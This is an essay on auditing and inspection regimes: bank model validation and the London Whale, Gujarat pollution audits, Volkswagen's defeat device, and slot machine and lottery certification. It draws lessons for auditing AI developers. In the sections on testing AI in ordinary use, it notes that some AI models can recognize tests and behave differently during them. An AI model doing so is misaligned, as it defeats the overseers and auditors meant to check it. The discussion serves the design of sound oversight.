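*Guidance on use of the internal models approach* uses these probabilities to define three zones. It was published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body whose standards national regulators write into their own rules. The last three columns below, derived from the guidance's figures, show the chance that a model falls in each zone, depending on how often losses really exceed its estimate.

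| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Accurate model (1% of days) | Losses exceed VaR on 2% of days | Losses exceed VaR on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

The multiplier scales the capital a bank must hold against trading losses, so a move from green to red can raise that requirement by about a third. Before acting on an amber result, the supervisor should encourage the bank to explain it, because good and bad models both often produce one. The US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required banks to count their exceptions once a quarter, over the preceding 250 business days.

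Even with a year of daily results, the test is fairly weak. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still falls in the green zone 44% of the time. A stricter limit would catch more of these models but also reject more accurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with three or more exceptions, they would reject 46% of the accurate ones. The committee chose three zones because no single limit keeps both kinds of error low.

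The count also treats a loss of \$11 million and a loss of \$1 billion alike. SR 11-7 recommended further tests, such as whether exceptions cluster, since five in one week may point to a different fault from five spread over a year. Fees can also hide a problem, because they add to the day's profit and may offset a trading loss. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore requires a second count, based on the profit or loss that the end-of-day positions would have made if nobody had traded afterwards. The higher of the two counts determines the zone.

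### Models that the bank buys

Banks buy many of their models, and the seller often treats the code as a trade secret. The bank is then in much the same position as a company that licenses a chatbot. Even so, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to validate the models they bought.

Under SR 11-7, the bank should get the vendor to explain the model's components, design and intended use, and to provide test results that show it works. The vendor should state the model's assumptions and limits, including uses for which it may be unsuitable. The bank should find out what data went into the model and whether that data is representative of its own customers. After the sale, the vendor should keep monitoring the model and tell its clients what it finds.

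The bank then runs its own tests. Without the code, it has to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It also compares the model's predictions with what its own borrowers did, because a credit score that works for a national lender may do badly at a bank that lends mostly to farmers. If the bank adjusts the model, it should record and justify the changes.

SR 11-7 also told banks to keep as much knowledge of a vendor's model as possible among their own staff, and to plan for the vendor closing, ending the contract or no longer supporting the model.

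The bank guidance is probably the best precedent for checking a model without its code, but the agencies treated the missing code as a limitation that other evidence had to make up for. The guidance also places the duty to check the model on the bank, so a vendor that refuses to explain its model does not violate it. The bank's main remedy is to buy from another vendor, which works if there are several vendors and the bank is a valuable customer. A small bank would have little leverage over a frontier AI developer.

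### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase approved the risk model behind one of the best-known failures in banking nine months after SR 11-7 was issued. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office in London took very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed one of them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. The bank lost \$6.2 billion in 2012, according to Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013).

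In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new model, and its reported VaR immediately fell by about half, according to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank later found that it had not implemented the new model properly and went back to the old one.

JPMorgan's own task force published its findings a year later. Kwak's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) drew attention to the report's appendix on the model. A mathematician in the London office had built the model, which ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets that someone had to fill in by copying and pasting. The bank's Model Review Group had called this process "error prone" and "not easily scalable" (report quoted in ISG Research, *The Spreadsheet and the Whale*, 2013), but approved the model on condition that the office automate the process.

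The office never automated the model. According to task force findings quoted by the consultancy Calleam, the model's creator ran it himself, under weak controls and with frequent changes to the formulas. Hern (2013), in *Is Excel the most dangerous piece of software in the world?*, writes that the reviewers discovered the missing automation and other errors only after the losses.

The most serious error was in a formula that measured how much a market rate had moved. *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* (Campbell, 2016) explains that the formula divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result was 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet returned 10/210, or 4.8%. Because the sum is twice the average, every change came out at half its true size. This made the market look calmer than it was and the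 VaR too low. The task force could not establish exactly how much the error lowered the VaR, or when it got into the spreadsheet, so it may not explain the whole drop.

Reading the design documents would probably not have exposed the error, because the modeller had meant to use the average. The surest way to find it was to open the spreadsheet or independently recalculate a few of its figures. SR 11-7 classifies these checks as ongoing monitoring. Someone would have had to repeat them whenever the formulas changed, and if the error entered after approval, no earlier review could have caught it.

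Benchmarking was another chance to catch the problem. SR 11-7 told banks to investigate when a model and its benchmark disagree, and the new model's figure was about half the old one's. But the office thought the old model was too cautious, so it saw the lower figure as an improvement.

Back-testing would probably have revealed a problem too, but more slowly. If daily results follow a normal distribution and an error halves a correct 99% VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days instead of 1%. On average, the fifth exception would then come about 40 trading days after 30 January, in late March, when the traders had already built up most of their position. The reviewers did back-test the model before approving it, but only on some of the days in a two-month period.

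The reviewers were also under pressure. A week before the switch, a trader emailed the modeller to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the review group hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the flaws, as quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. Kwak points out that banks tend to act on errors that overstate risk but can miss errors that understate it. An AI developer has the same bias if its staff re-examine only the tests that delay a release.

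The government's examiners didn't stop the losses either, although they worked at JPMorgan throughout. A US Senate investigation found in 2013 that the OCC had received reports of the breached limits and the change of model but had not followed them up. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also called for better supervision, in a report that beSpacific summarized in *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes*.

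An auditor who checked only whether JPMorgan had a sound review procedure would have found an independent review group, a written approval and a list of required fixes, but would not have learned whether anyone had made the fixes. The bank's board later asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and more regular internal audits of the risk managers, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013).

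### The 2026 revision and generative AI

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. It is meant mainly for banks with more than \$30 billion in assets. The agencies dropped the call to review every model at least once a year, the passage on logging code changes, and the advice to plan for the loss of a vendor. They also wrote that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the validators' place in the organisation. This is partly true, but at JPMorgan the traders' pressure on the reviewers seems to have been part of the problem.

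Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring SR 26-2, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic such as that found in spreadsheets, and SR 26-2 omits the earlier explicit warning about spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still have qualified as a model because it applied statistical theory.

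The guidance mentions generative AI only in a footnote, where the agencies call generative and agentic models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them. A bank that uses a chatbot must therefore work out suitable controls from its general risk policies, with less specific federal guidance than it has for checking an ordinary credit score. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative ones. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model. For models whose theory is hard to examine, the agencies suggest that validators might use interpretability measures, which try to explain how a model reaches its results, or comparisons with other models.

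### What AI developers could borrow

An AI developer could give a validation group the authority to block a release, but it is harder to tell whether the group uses that authority. SR 11-7 suggests looking for cases in which validators got a model changed. An outside auditor could likewise ask a developer which releases its safety staff had delayed or altered. If there were none over a long period, the auditor would have reason to investigate further.

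Governments could also station examiners at AI companies, and some outside evaluators have already worked inside one. Resident examiners could watch as a company replaces a model or loosens a filter between annual audits. They would need legal powers, strict confidentiality and, judging by the London Whale case, time to follow up on what they see.

Duties on the buyer may be the easiest part to copy, because a developer can give buyers much of what they need to meet those duties without revealing its code. A hospital could demand evidence about a model's training data, tests and known weaknesses, then try the model on its own records. But buyers mainly test for harms they would suffer themselves. The hospital would check whether the model misreads prescriptions, but would have little reason to check whether it helps someone design a pathogen.

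The statistical side of bank supervision transfers less well to AI. A VaR model has one narrow purpose and produces one number, which supervisors can compare with the next day's trading results. A general-purpose AI model does thousands of jobs, and there is no agreed way to score many of its answers. Developers could still back-test some claims. Before release, a company could forecast how often its model will break a particular rule, then check the forecast against a random sample of real use after release. This method wouldn't work for the worst harms because they are too rare. A model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year would have a 90% chance of causing none in its first year.

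## Factories and diesel cars: two industrial inspections that were cheated

The reviewers at JPMorgan had to judge a model that powerful colleagues wanted approved. An outside auditor faces similar pressure when the client chooses and pays it, as Enron did. One scandal cannot show how much that arrangement matters, because nobody knows what the same auditor would have reported if someone else had paid. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to answering that question.

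### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of the factories discussed here had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

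*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit scheme with strict formal rules. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (\$480) for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. The researchers inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

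They ran their experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 factories in two industrial regions, most of them textile plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system. For the others, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
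3. Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced, typically about ten days later, and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Repeat visits at this rate are good at catching habitual cheating. If an auditor invents the results of ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that none is repeated is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An auditor who invents only one result would still have an 80% chance of avoiding a repeat visit.

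Near the end of the second year, the engineers also measured chimney emissions at a sample of factories in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the results with the auditors' reports. For airborne dust, the auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

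The engineers did not find the cluster of figures just under the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if it had an innocent cause, such as factories spending exactly enough to comply or officials setting the limit where most factories already were. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Auditors who hadn't measured anything probably wrote down a figure slightly below the limit, whether the factory was very dirty or very clean.

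Under the reforms, false reports of compliance fell by 81% across all pollutants, from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Auditors in the reformed group still shaded some results, putting 39% of dust readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Within the same firm, auditors reported more pollution at the factories that neither chose nor paid them, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from attracting more honest firms.

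The factories responded too, though less dramatically. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower in the reformed group than in the ordinary one, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group raise this figure, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

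Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they expected an honest report to lead the regulator to punish them. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit.

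Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that some would do little alone. An auditor could collect a higher fee without measuring anything if nobody checked, and repeat visits would be a weak threat if factories still preferred lenient auditors. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which is the best clue to a separate effect. But the researchers did not randomize that step, so something else may have changed at the same time. They tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about \$1,300 per factory and brought \$7,300 in benefits.

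### Who could pay the auditors of AI

AI assessors also depend on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Even an assessor that takes no payment needs the developer's permission to see the next model, which may discourage it from publishing a harsh finding about the current one. But Stein and colleagues, summarizing research on auditing, note that the hope of being hired again encourages good work when a public body selects the auditor.

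Other possible payers include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and the industry as a whole through a levy. A levy on listed companies already funds the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payer, because there is little evidence on how these options perform, but they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it should want an accurate audit. It has less reason to care about harms its policies exclude, which may include the most catastrophic ones.

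Changing who pays the auditor is not enough. If a levy covered the fee but each developer still picked its own auditor, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. The factories in Gujarat could no longer choose or pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's old system already limited how long an auditor could serve one factory, and nearly a third of its readings still falsely showed compliance.

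Copying all of the Gujarat reforms would be harder with AI. Gujarat had hundreds of fairly similar factories and about 40 audit firms, while AI has few frontier developers and few teams able to audit them. Assigning auditors at random offers less protection when there are only a handful to choose from, and each new auditor would spend months learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this.

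The engineers repeated the auditor's measurements at the same chimney with the same technology. A second AI auditor could rerun a random share of the first one's tests, provided that the developer kept the exact version of the model and its filters. But there is no comparable way to repeat an interview about why managers approved a release. Accounting has not solved this problem either. PCAOB inspectors mainly review the auditor's files, which can be well kept and still support a wrong conclusion.

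Even if a regulator assigned the auditor and paid it in full, the developer would still control access. It could delay handing over documents or restrict the auditor's tests unless a law or contract required it to cooperate.

### A test that every carmaker knew in advance

Even after the reform in Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls properly just for that day. Volkswagen's diesel cars did much the same automatically, using software that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them.

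Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are toxic at high concentrations and contribute to smog. For decades, regulators in the US and Europe approved new cars by measuring their exhaust in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers while its driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main US schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles per hour, according to *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues. Regulators publish the schedule and the other test conditions so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer is treated the same. As a result, every manufacturer also knows exactly what the car will have to do.

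Manufacturers have a reason to exploit this, because reducing NOx can clog a car's soot filter. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but creates more soot. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint in which New York's attorney general said that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the company had to meet a standard of 120,000.

US regulators also checked documents. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, explains that a manufacturer applying for approval must list and justify every auxiliary device that alters the emission controls (ICCT 2016). Under these rules, a *defeat device* is anything, including software, that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen left its defeat device off the list, so an auditor who checked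 only that the list existed and that every item on it had a justification would have found nothing wrong.

General Motors had used a similar trick earlier. From 1991 to 1995, it sold Cadillacs whose engines ran differently, and emitted more carbon monoxide, when the air conditioning was on. Regulators tested cars with it off, so the extra carbon monoxide did not show up in the results. The company paid an \$11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

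### Three cars on the road in California

The tests that exposed Volkswagen were meant to show European legislators that cleaner diesels were feasible, not to find fraud. Diesel cars in Europe emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. American limits were stricter, so the ICCT asked for tests of European diesels sold in the US, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia University team that ran the tests. The university had proposed a budget of about \$194,000 and received about \$69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

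In spring 2013, the engineers put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes through Californian cities, motorways and hills. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) called them only Vehicles A, B and C. West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens. California's regulator also tested those two on the rollers in its own laboratory. The table gives their NOx emissions as multiples of the US limit, about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

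| Car | NOx on the road | NOx on the rollers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.5 times the limit |
| Vehicle B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.4 times the limit |
| Vehicle C (another manufacturer) | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills | – |

Both Volkswagens passed the official test comfortably. Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for fault codes beforehand and found none. Cold engines couldn't explain the higher emissions on the road either, because the road trips started with warm engines, which should emit less. Vehicle C mostly stayed within the limit on the same roads, so the limit could be met outside a laboratory.

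These results fell well short of proving cheating. Vehicle B met the limit when it cruised at a steady 120 kilometres per hour on flat stretches of a 4,000-kilometre trip. Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to three individual cars. Some gap between road and laboratory results is normal. In West Virginia University's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Dan Carder, one of the engineers, said that the team would not be surprised by road results three to four times the laboratory figure, and that the US had no on-road standard for cars against which to judge them.

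Outsiders had found a discrepancy, but only Volkswagen could explain it, and the company did not do so for more than a year. The engineers delivered their report in May 2014. That December, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall, which it said would fix a technical problem. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. Volkswagen engineers admitted on 3 September 2015 that the cars contained a defeat device, and the EPA publicly accused the company two weeks later. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

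The road tests therefore needed a regulator's support, because the university could publish its measurements but could not have kept new models off the market to force an answer.

### What the firmware added

Contag and colleagues later worked out how the deception operated by analysing firmware, the software inside the engine's control unit. They did not have the source code, so they reconstructed the logic from compiled programs, some from Volkswagen's own portal for repair shops, and from technical documents by the supplier, Bosch, that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online.

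The software used a variable with the innocuous name "acoustic condition". When the engine started under ordinary conditions, the software ran the car cleanly, as if it were in a test. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. For each official test it was programmed to detect, it stored upper and lower limits on the distance the car should have covered at each moment. For example, a car that has gone ten miles after ten minutes cannot be following the main US schedule, which takes half an hour to cover eleven. Once the distance had fallen outside the limits for every stored test, the software switched to a dirtier mode for real roads.

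This design erred toward treating ordinary driving as a test, which was the safer mistake for Volkswagen. The car would only run cleanly for a while, whereas failing to detect a real test would have exposed the company.

The device became more sophisticated over time. Versions from 2005 and 2006 stored no test profiles, those from 2007 had five, and later ones had seven and then ten. Some firmware from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. If the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second, the software could rule out a test.

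Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for this kind of logic. It successfully analysed 924 firmware files, typically in less than two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. In 333 of these, at least one test profile was active. The researchers also found strong evidence, which exhaust measurements could not have provided, that Bosch had written the code and that the carmakers had enabled it by setting its parameters.

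They found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test, its software reduced how often the car cleaned the catalyst that traps NOx. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, which may have been literally true, since a timer doesn't need to detect one. The company had not acknowledged the device when the study came out.

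The Fiat case also shows a limit of automated code review. The search program looked for stored test profiles, and the Fiat had none. The researchers found the timer by hand, after a German environmental group said its own tests showed the car exceeding the limits. Access to the code made the search much faster once people knew what to look for, but the suspicious cars had been identified by measuring their exhaust.

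### Europe moves part of the test to the road

European regulators knew about the gap between laboratory and road emissions before the scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled emissions measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. Most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add road tests to the approval of new cars.

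The scandal made the case much harder to resist. According to the University of Michigan, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. Average emissions were more than six times the limit. Many manufacturers did not deny that their software reduced the emission controls, but argued that it was exempt because the law allows a car to protect its engine under heavy strain.

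Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. The route combines town, country and motorway driving, and traffic and weather make each trip a little different. The law at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, and later up to 1.43 times. Critics saw the allowance as a concession to manufacturers, although some margin was reasonable because portable instruments are less precise. The road test still has rules about temperature, route and driving style, so software could in principle try to recognize it, but that would be much harder than recognizing a laboratory test that follows a single published schedule.

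Researchers have also become better at finding suspicious software from the outside. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step method based entirely on vehicle tests and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz cars. For *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder of West Virginia University tested other American diesels with portable instruments. Jeeps from 2015 emitted four to eight times the NOx limit in urban and rural driving, and some Ram pickups reached about 25 times the limit on the motorway.

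It is debatable how much such numbers prove without the code. For most tests, ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* calls emissions above three or four times the limit "extreme" and treats them as a sign that an illegal defeat device is almost certainly present. About 42% of 1,400 official tests under controlled conditions exceeded that threshold. Carder's team considered a similar gap unsurprising on road trips, which vary more than controlled tests. A high reading is a good reason to demand an explanation, but whether the cause is illegal depends on what the software does and why. To learn that, an investigator needs the code, an honest engineer or a confession.

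### Testing AI systems in ordinary use

The Volkswagen case is encouraging, up to a point, for auditing without access to code. A small university team with a modest budget exposed a fraud that years of official tests had missed, and it did so without seeing the cars' software. The team succeeded because it tested ordinary cars in conditions the manufacturer had not programmed for. More laboratory tests on the same schedule would not have caught the fraud, because the cars would have passed those too.

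An AI auditor could use the same approach by testing a product through ordinary customer accounts, at times and with questions that the developer does not know in advance. This is especially important because some AI models can recognize tests even if no engineer programmed them to. The accounts would have to look like those of real customers, because a developer can see every request that reaches its servers. Volkswagen, by comparison, could not see who was driving its cars. This method could not be used to test a model that the company uses only internally.

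The engineers in California also had a legal limit in grams, an instrument that measured the pollutant directly, and a reading for every kilometre. An AI auditor would have none of these when testing whether a chatbot would help a terrorist.

The second stage, in which investigators used the code to explain the suspicious results, would also be harder with a language model. UC San Diego's account quotes Kirill Levchenko, one of the firmware researchers, as saying that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore", and calls for new techniques to check software that may hide its behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers had written the test's boundaries into the firmware, where someone reading it carefully could find them. A language model that learned to behave differently during tests would probably contain no such list, so an investigator would have to study its weights.

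## Gambling and voting machines: inspectors who read the code in confidence

Volkswagen could get its diesels approved without handing over their source code, but slot machine makers in Nevada and many other places with legal casinos must give theirs to a testing laboratory, which reads it and keeps it secret.

Players can hardly check a machine for themselves. Nevada requires each machine to pay back at least 75% of the money wagered in the long run. Suppose a player wants to know whether a one-dollar machine pays back 75% or 90%. Suppose also that its payouts have a standard deviation of \$10 per play because the big prizes are rare. After 10,000 plays, the player's estimate would still have a standard error of 10 cents per dollar wagered, too large to tell the two rates apart reliably. Someone with the program and the table of prizes can calculate the rate. *Gaming Regulation and Mathematics*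 (2002), a law review article, argues that in most cases only the government can get the information needed to assure players that a game is fair.

### How Nevada approves a slot machine

A 2012 amendment to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* let registered private laboratories inspect and certify gambling machines. The best known, Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), also publishes GLI-11, a technical standard that many regulators use. According to GLI's *Submit New Software*, a manufacturer applying under GLI-11 sends the complete source code, the calculations behind the payout percentages, the manuals, and instructions for emulating the machine.

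The laboratory can study some parts of the code less closely than others. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's current *Regulation 14* (2026) defines a "control program" as the software that determines whether a player wins or loses, from the random numbers to the payment. The definition leaves out most graphics and sound. Ontario's regulator, AGCO, requires an independent review of the source code of every new control program and decides case by case whether a modification needs another review.

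Reviewers examine the random number generator most closely. Under GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements* (2018), they read its source code, run statistical tests on its output, and verify the software. The manufacturer must resubmit the generator if its code changes, it moves to a different microprocessor, or it has to produce numbers outside the tested range. In a simple statistical test, the laboratory might draw a million numbers from 1 to 49 and check that each turns up about 20,400 times. This can expose a biased generator, but someone has to read the code to find one whose numbers look random yet are predictable to a person who knows how it works.

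The manufacturer pays the laboratory, and they agree the fee between themselves, which is the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. Nevada tries to compensate with strict rules for the laboratories:

- They may have no financial interest in any manufacturer and no part in designing machines.
- They must check the backgrounds of their inspectors. An inspector who has recently worked for a manufacturer must wait a year before certifying any product they worked on there.
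- They must keep everything they receive confidential and control access to it.
- The Board approves their test methods in advance and can enter their premises at any time.

At the end, the laboratory signs a statement under penalty of perjury that the machine meets Nevada's rules. It also attests that the source code it reviewed produces "materially identical software" to the program it tested, because a manufacturer could otherwise show reviewers one program and sell another.

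The Board then does its own review, charging \$200 an hour and requiring a deposit of at least \$13,000, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). It may order a trial in a casino, normally for up to 180 days. Its staff also write an explanation of how the machine works, which the manufacturer must either correct or certify as accurate under penalty of perjury. AI auditors could copy this certification requirement cheaply. A developer that had to swear to the auditor's description of its safeguards would find it harder to claim later that the auditor had misunderstood them.

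### Matching the approved program to the running one

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file of any size. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and if the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash.

The laboratory's report to the Board includes a hash of each relevant file as it will appear in the installed machine. CasinoVendors' *Ask the Slot Expert* notes that regulators may later make random inspections on the casino floor. They can calculate the hash again there. If the two hashes match, the machine is running the approved program, and the inspector can confirm this without having the source code or knowing how to read it.

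Nevada's rule names an older formula, SHA-1, though it allows others with the Board's approval. In 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their method requires the attacker to create both files, so it wouldn't help a thief replace a program that somebody else had written. But a dishonest programmer at the manufacturer could in principle use it to prepare a harmless version and a rigged one. Newer formulas such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

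The check also depends on the inspector and the inspector's equipment. Ron Harris, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s, examined gambling software for flaws and had access to manufacturers' source code. He rigged some slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain order. According to accounts of the case, he altered the Board's testing equipment so that colleagues installed his code while checking the machines. He then worked out how to predict the numbers in a keno game. In 1995 an accomplice won \$100,000 at keno in Atlantic City, the casino became suspicious, and investigators traced the scheme to Harris, who went to prison. *Backdooring the Lottery and Other Security Tales in Gaming*, a 2017 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, included his keno attack in its history of such frauds.

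Harris could profit from the code without leaking it. An AI auditor who learned exactly how a developer's filters work could similarly evade them or sell the method. Nevada's current requirements for background checks and peer review reduce this risk, but companies are right to count it as a drawback of showing their code to outsiders.

### The lottery generator that passed its review

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built number-drawing computers and sold them to state lotteries. He also wrote their software. The program normally calculated the winning numbers from an unpredictable starting number, or seed, supplied by a reading from a radiation counter. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), Tipton added code that replaced this seed with a predictable one if the draw took place after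 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year.

These conditions hold on fewer than one evening a year on average (3 × 2/7, or about 0.86). On any other day, a laboratory could have tested the output indefinitely and found it properly random. For the Iowa draw of 29 December 2010, the code cut the possible results from 10,939,383 to a few hundred, few enough that Tipton could buy tickets for them. Iowa authorities linked the scheme to six jackpots in five states, according to Tama-Toledo News' *Brother is charged in fixed lottery jackpots* (2016).

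The official records suggest that the reviewers approved a clean file and Tipton installed a different one, although people often describe this as a case in which a laboratory certified a rigged generator. A consultant compared the file on Wisconsin's machines with the original that the association would have submitted for outside verification, and the two did not match. Iowa's complaint, as reported in Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016), likewise described a file that differed from the one verified in an earlier security audit and contained two additional pieces of code.

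Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who collected one of the jackpots, told investigators that Tipton had described compiling the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, then substituting his own file with the same size and checksum. This fits the forensic evidence, although it is second-hand and Rhodes was a defendant. Tipton himself said, in a New York Times article reprinted by Artful Living, that he inserted the code only once, and that machines containing it went out across the country after GLI approved the code. This could mean that GLI had the rigged version in front of it. The comparison of files seems the better evidence, but the complaint does not name the laboratory or describe what its staff read.

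If Rhodes was right about the checksum, a cryptographic hash would probably have exposed the switch, provided somebody other than Tipton calculated it and compared it with the laboratory's copy. A checksum is a simpler calculation designed to catch accidental errors, and a programmer can often make a file match one by adjusting a few characters. But the lotteries relied heavily on Tipton, who was present for some of the regular security audits of Wisconsin's machines. Those machines stayed in service until 2013.

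Tipton's colleagues eventually recognized his voice in a video of a man buying the winning Iowa ticket. Prosecutors could examine only hard drives that had been wiped, and at his 2015 trial they suggested that he had used a self-deleting program on a thumb drive. They won a conviction, but their theory was wrong. Wisconsin had kept its old machines in storage, and in early 2016 experts found the code on them. They set up the original machines to repeat the suspicious draws and got the same winning numbers.

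The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the first conviction in 2017 because the investigation had taken too long, Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* reported. By then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years for it. The association agreed to pay \$4.3 million to settle a claim by players who had bought tickets for the tainted draws, according to WHDH's *Lottery group settles with winner who sought bigger prize*.

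### Voting machines and the limits of certification

The US government checks voting machines in much the same way. The Election Assistance Commission adopted version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG 2.0) in 2021. The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory and gives it the source code. Reviewers check, among other things, whether the code follows a recognized style, handles errors properly and rejects malformed input. The laboratory also oversees a "trusted build", in which it compiles the reviewed code on a clean computer and records the hashes of the result. Election officials can later check the software on their machines against those hashes.

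VVSG 2.0 requires *software independence*, which means that an undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. The standard therefore does not depend on reviewers finding every fault. In practice, voters usually mark or check a paper ballot that officials can count by hand.

California had shown in 2007 why this backstop is needed. Its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, had the University of California assemble teams of computer scientists to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, all of which already had federal and state approval. Some teams read the source code under confidentiality agreements, while others attacked the machines. Within about two months they found serious weaknesses in all three systems. An attacker with access to one machine could plant software that spread to others through the equipment officials used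 to prepare elections and count votes. Published studies had already described some of Diebold's flaws. Bowen withdrew approval of the three systems and restored it only under strict conditions.

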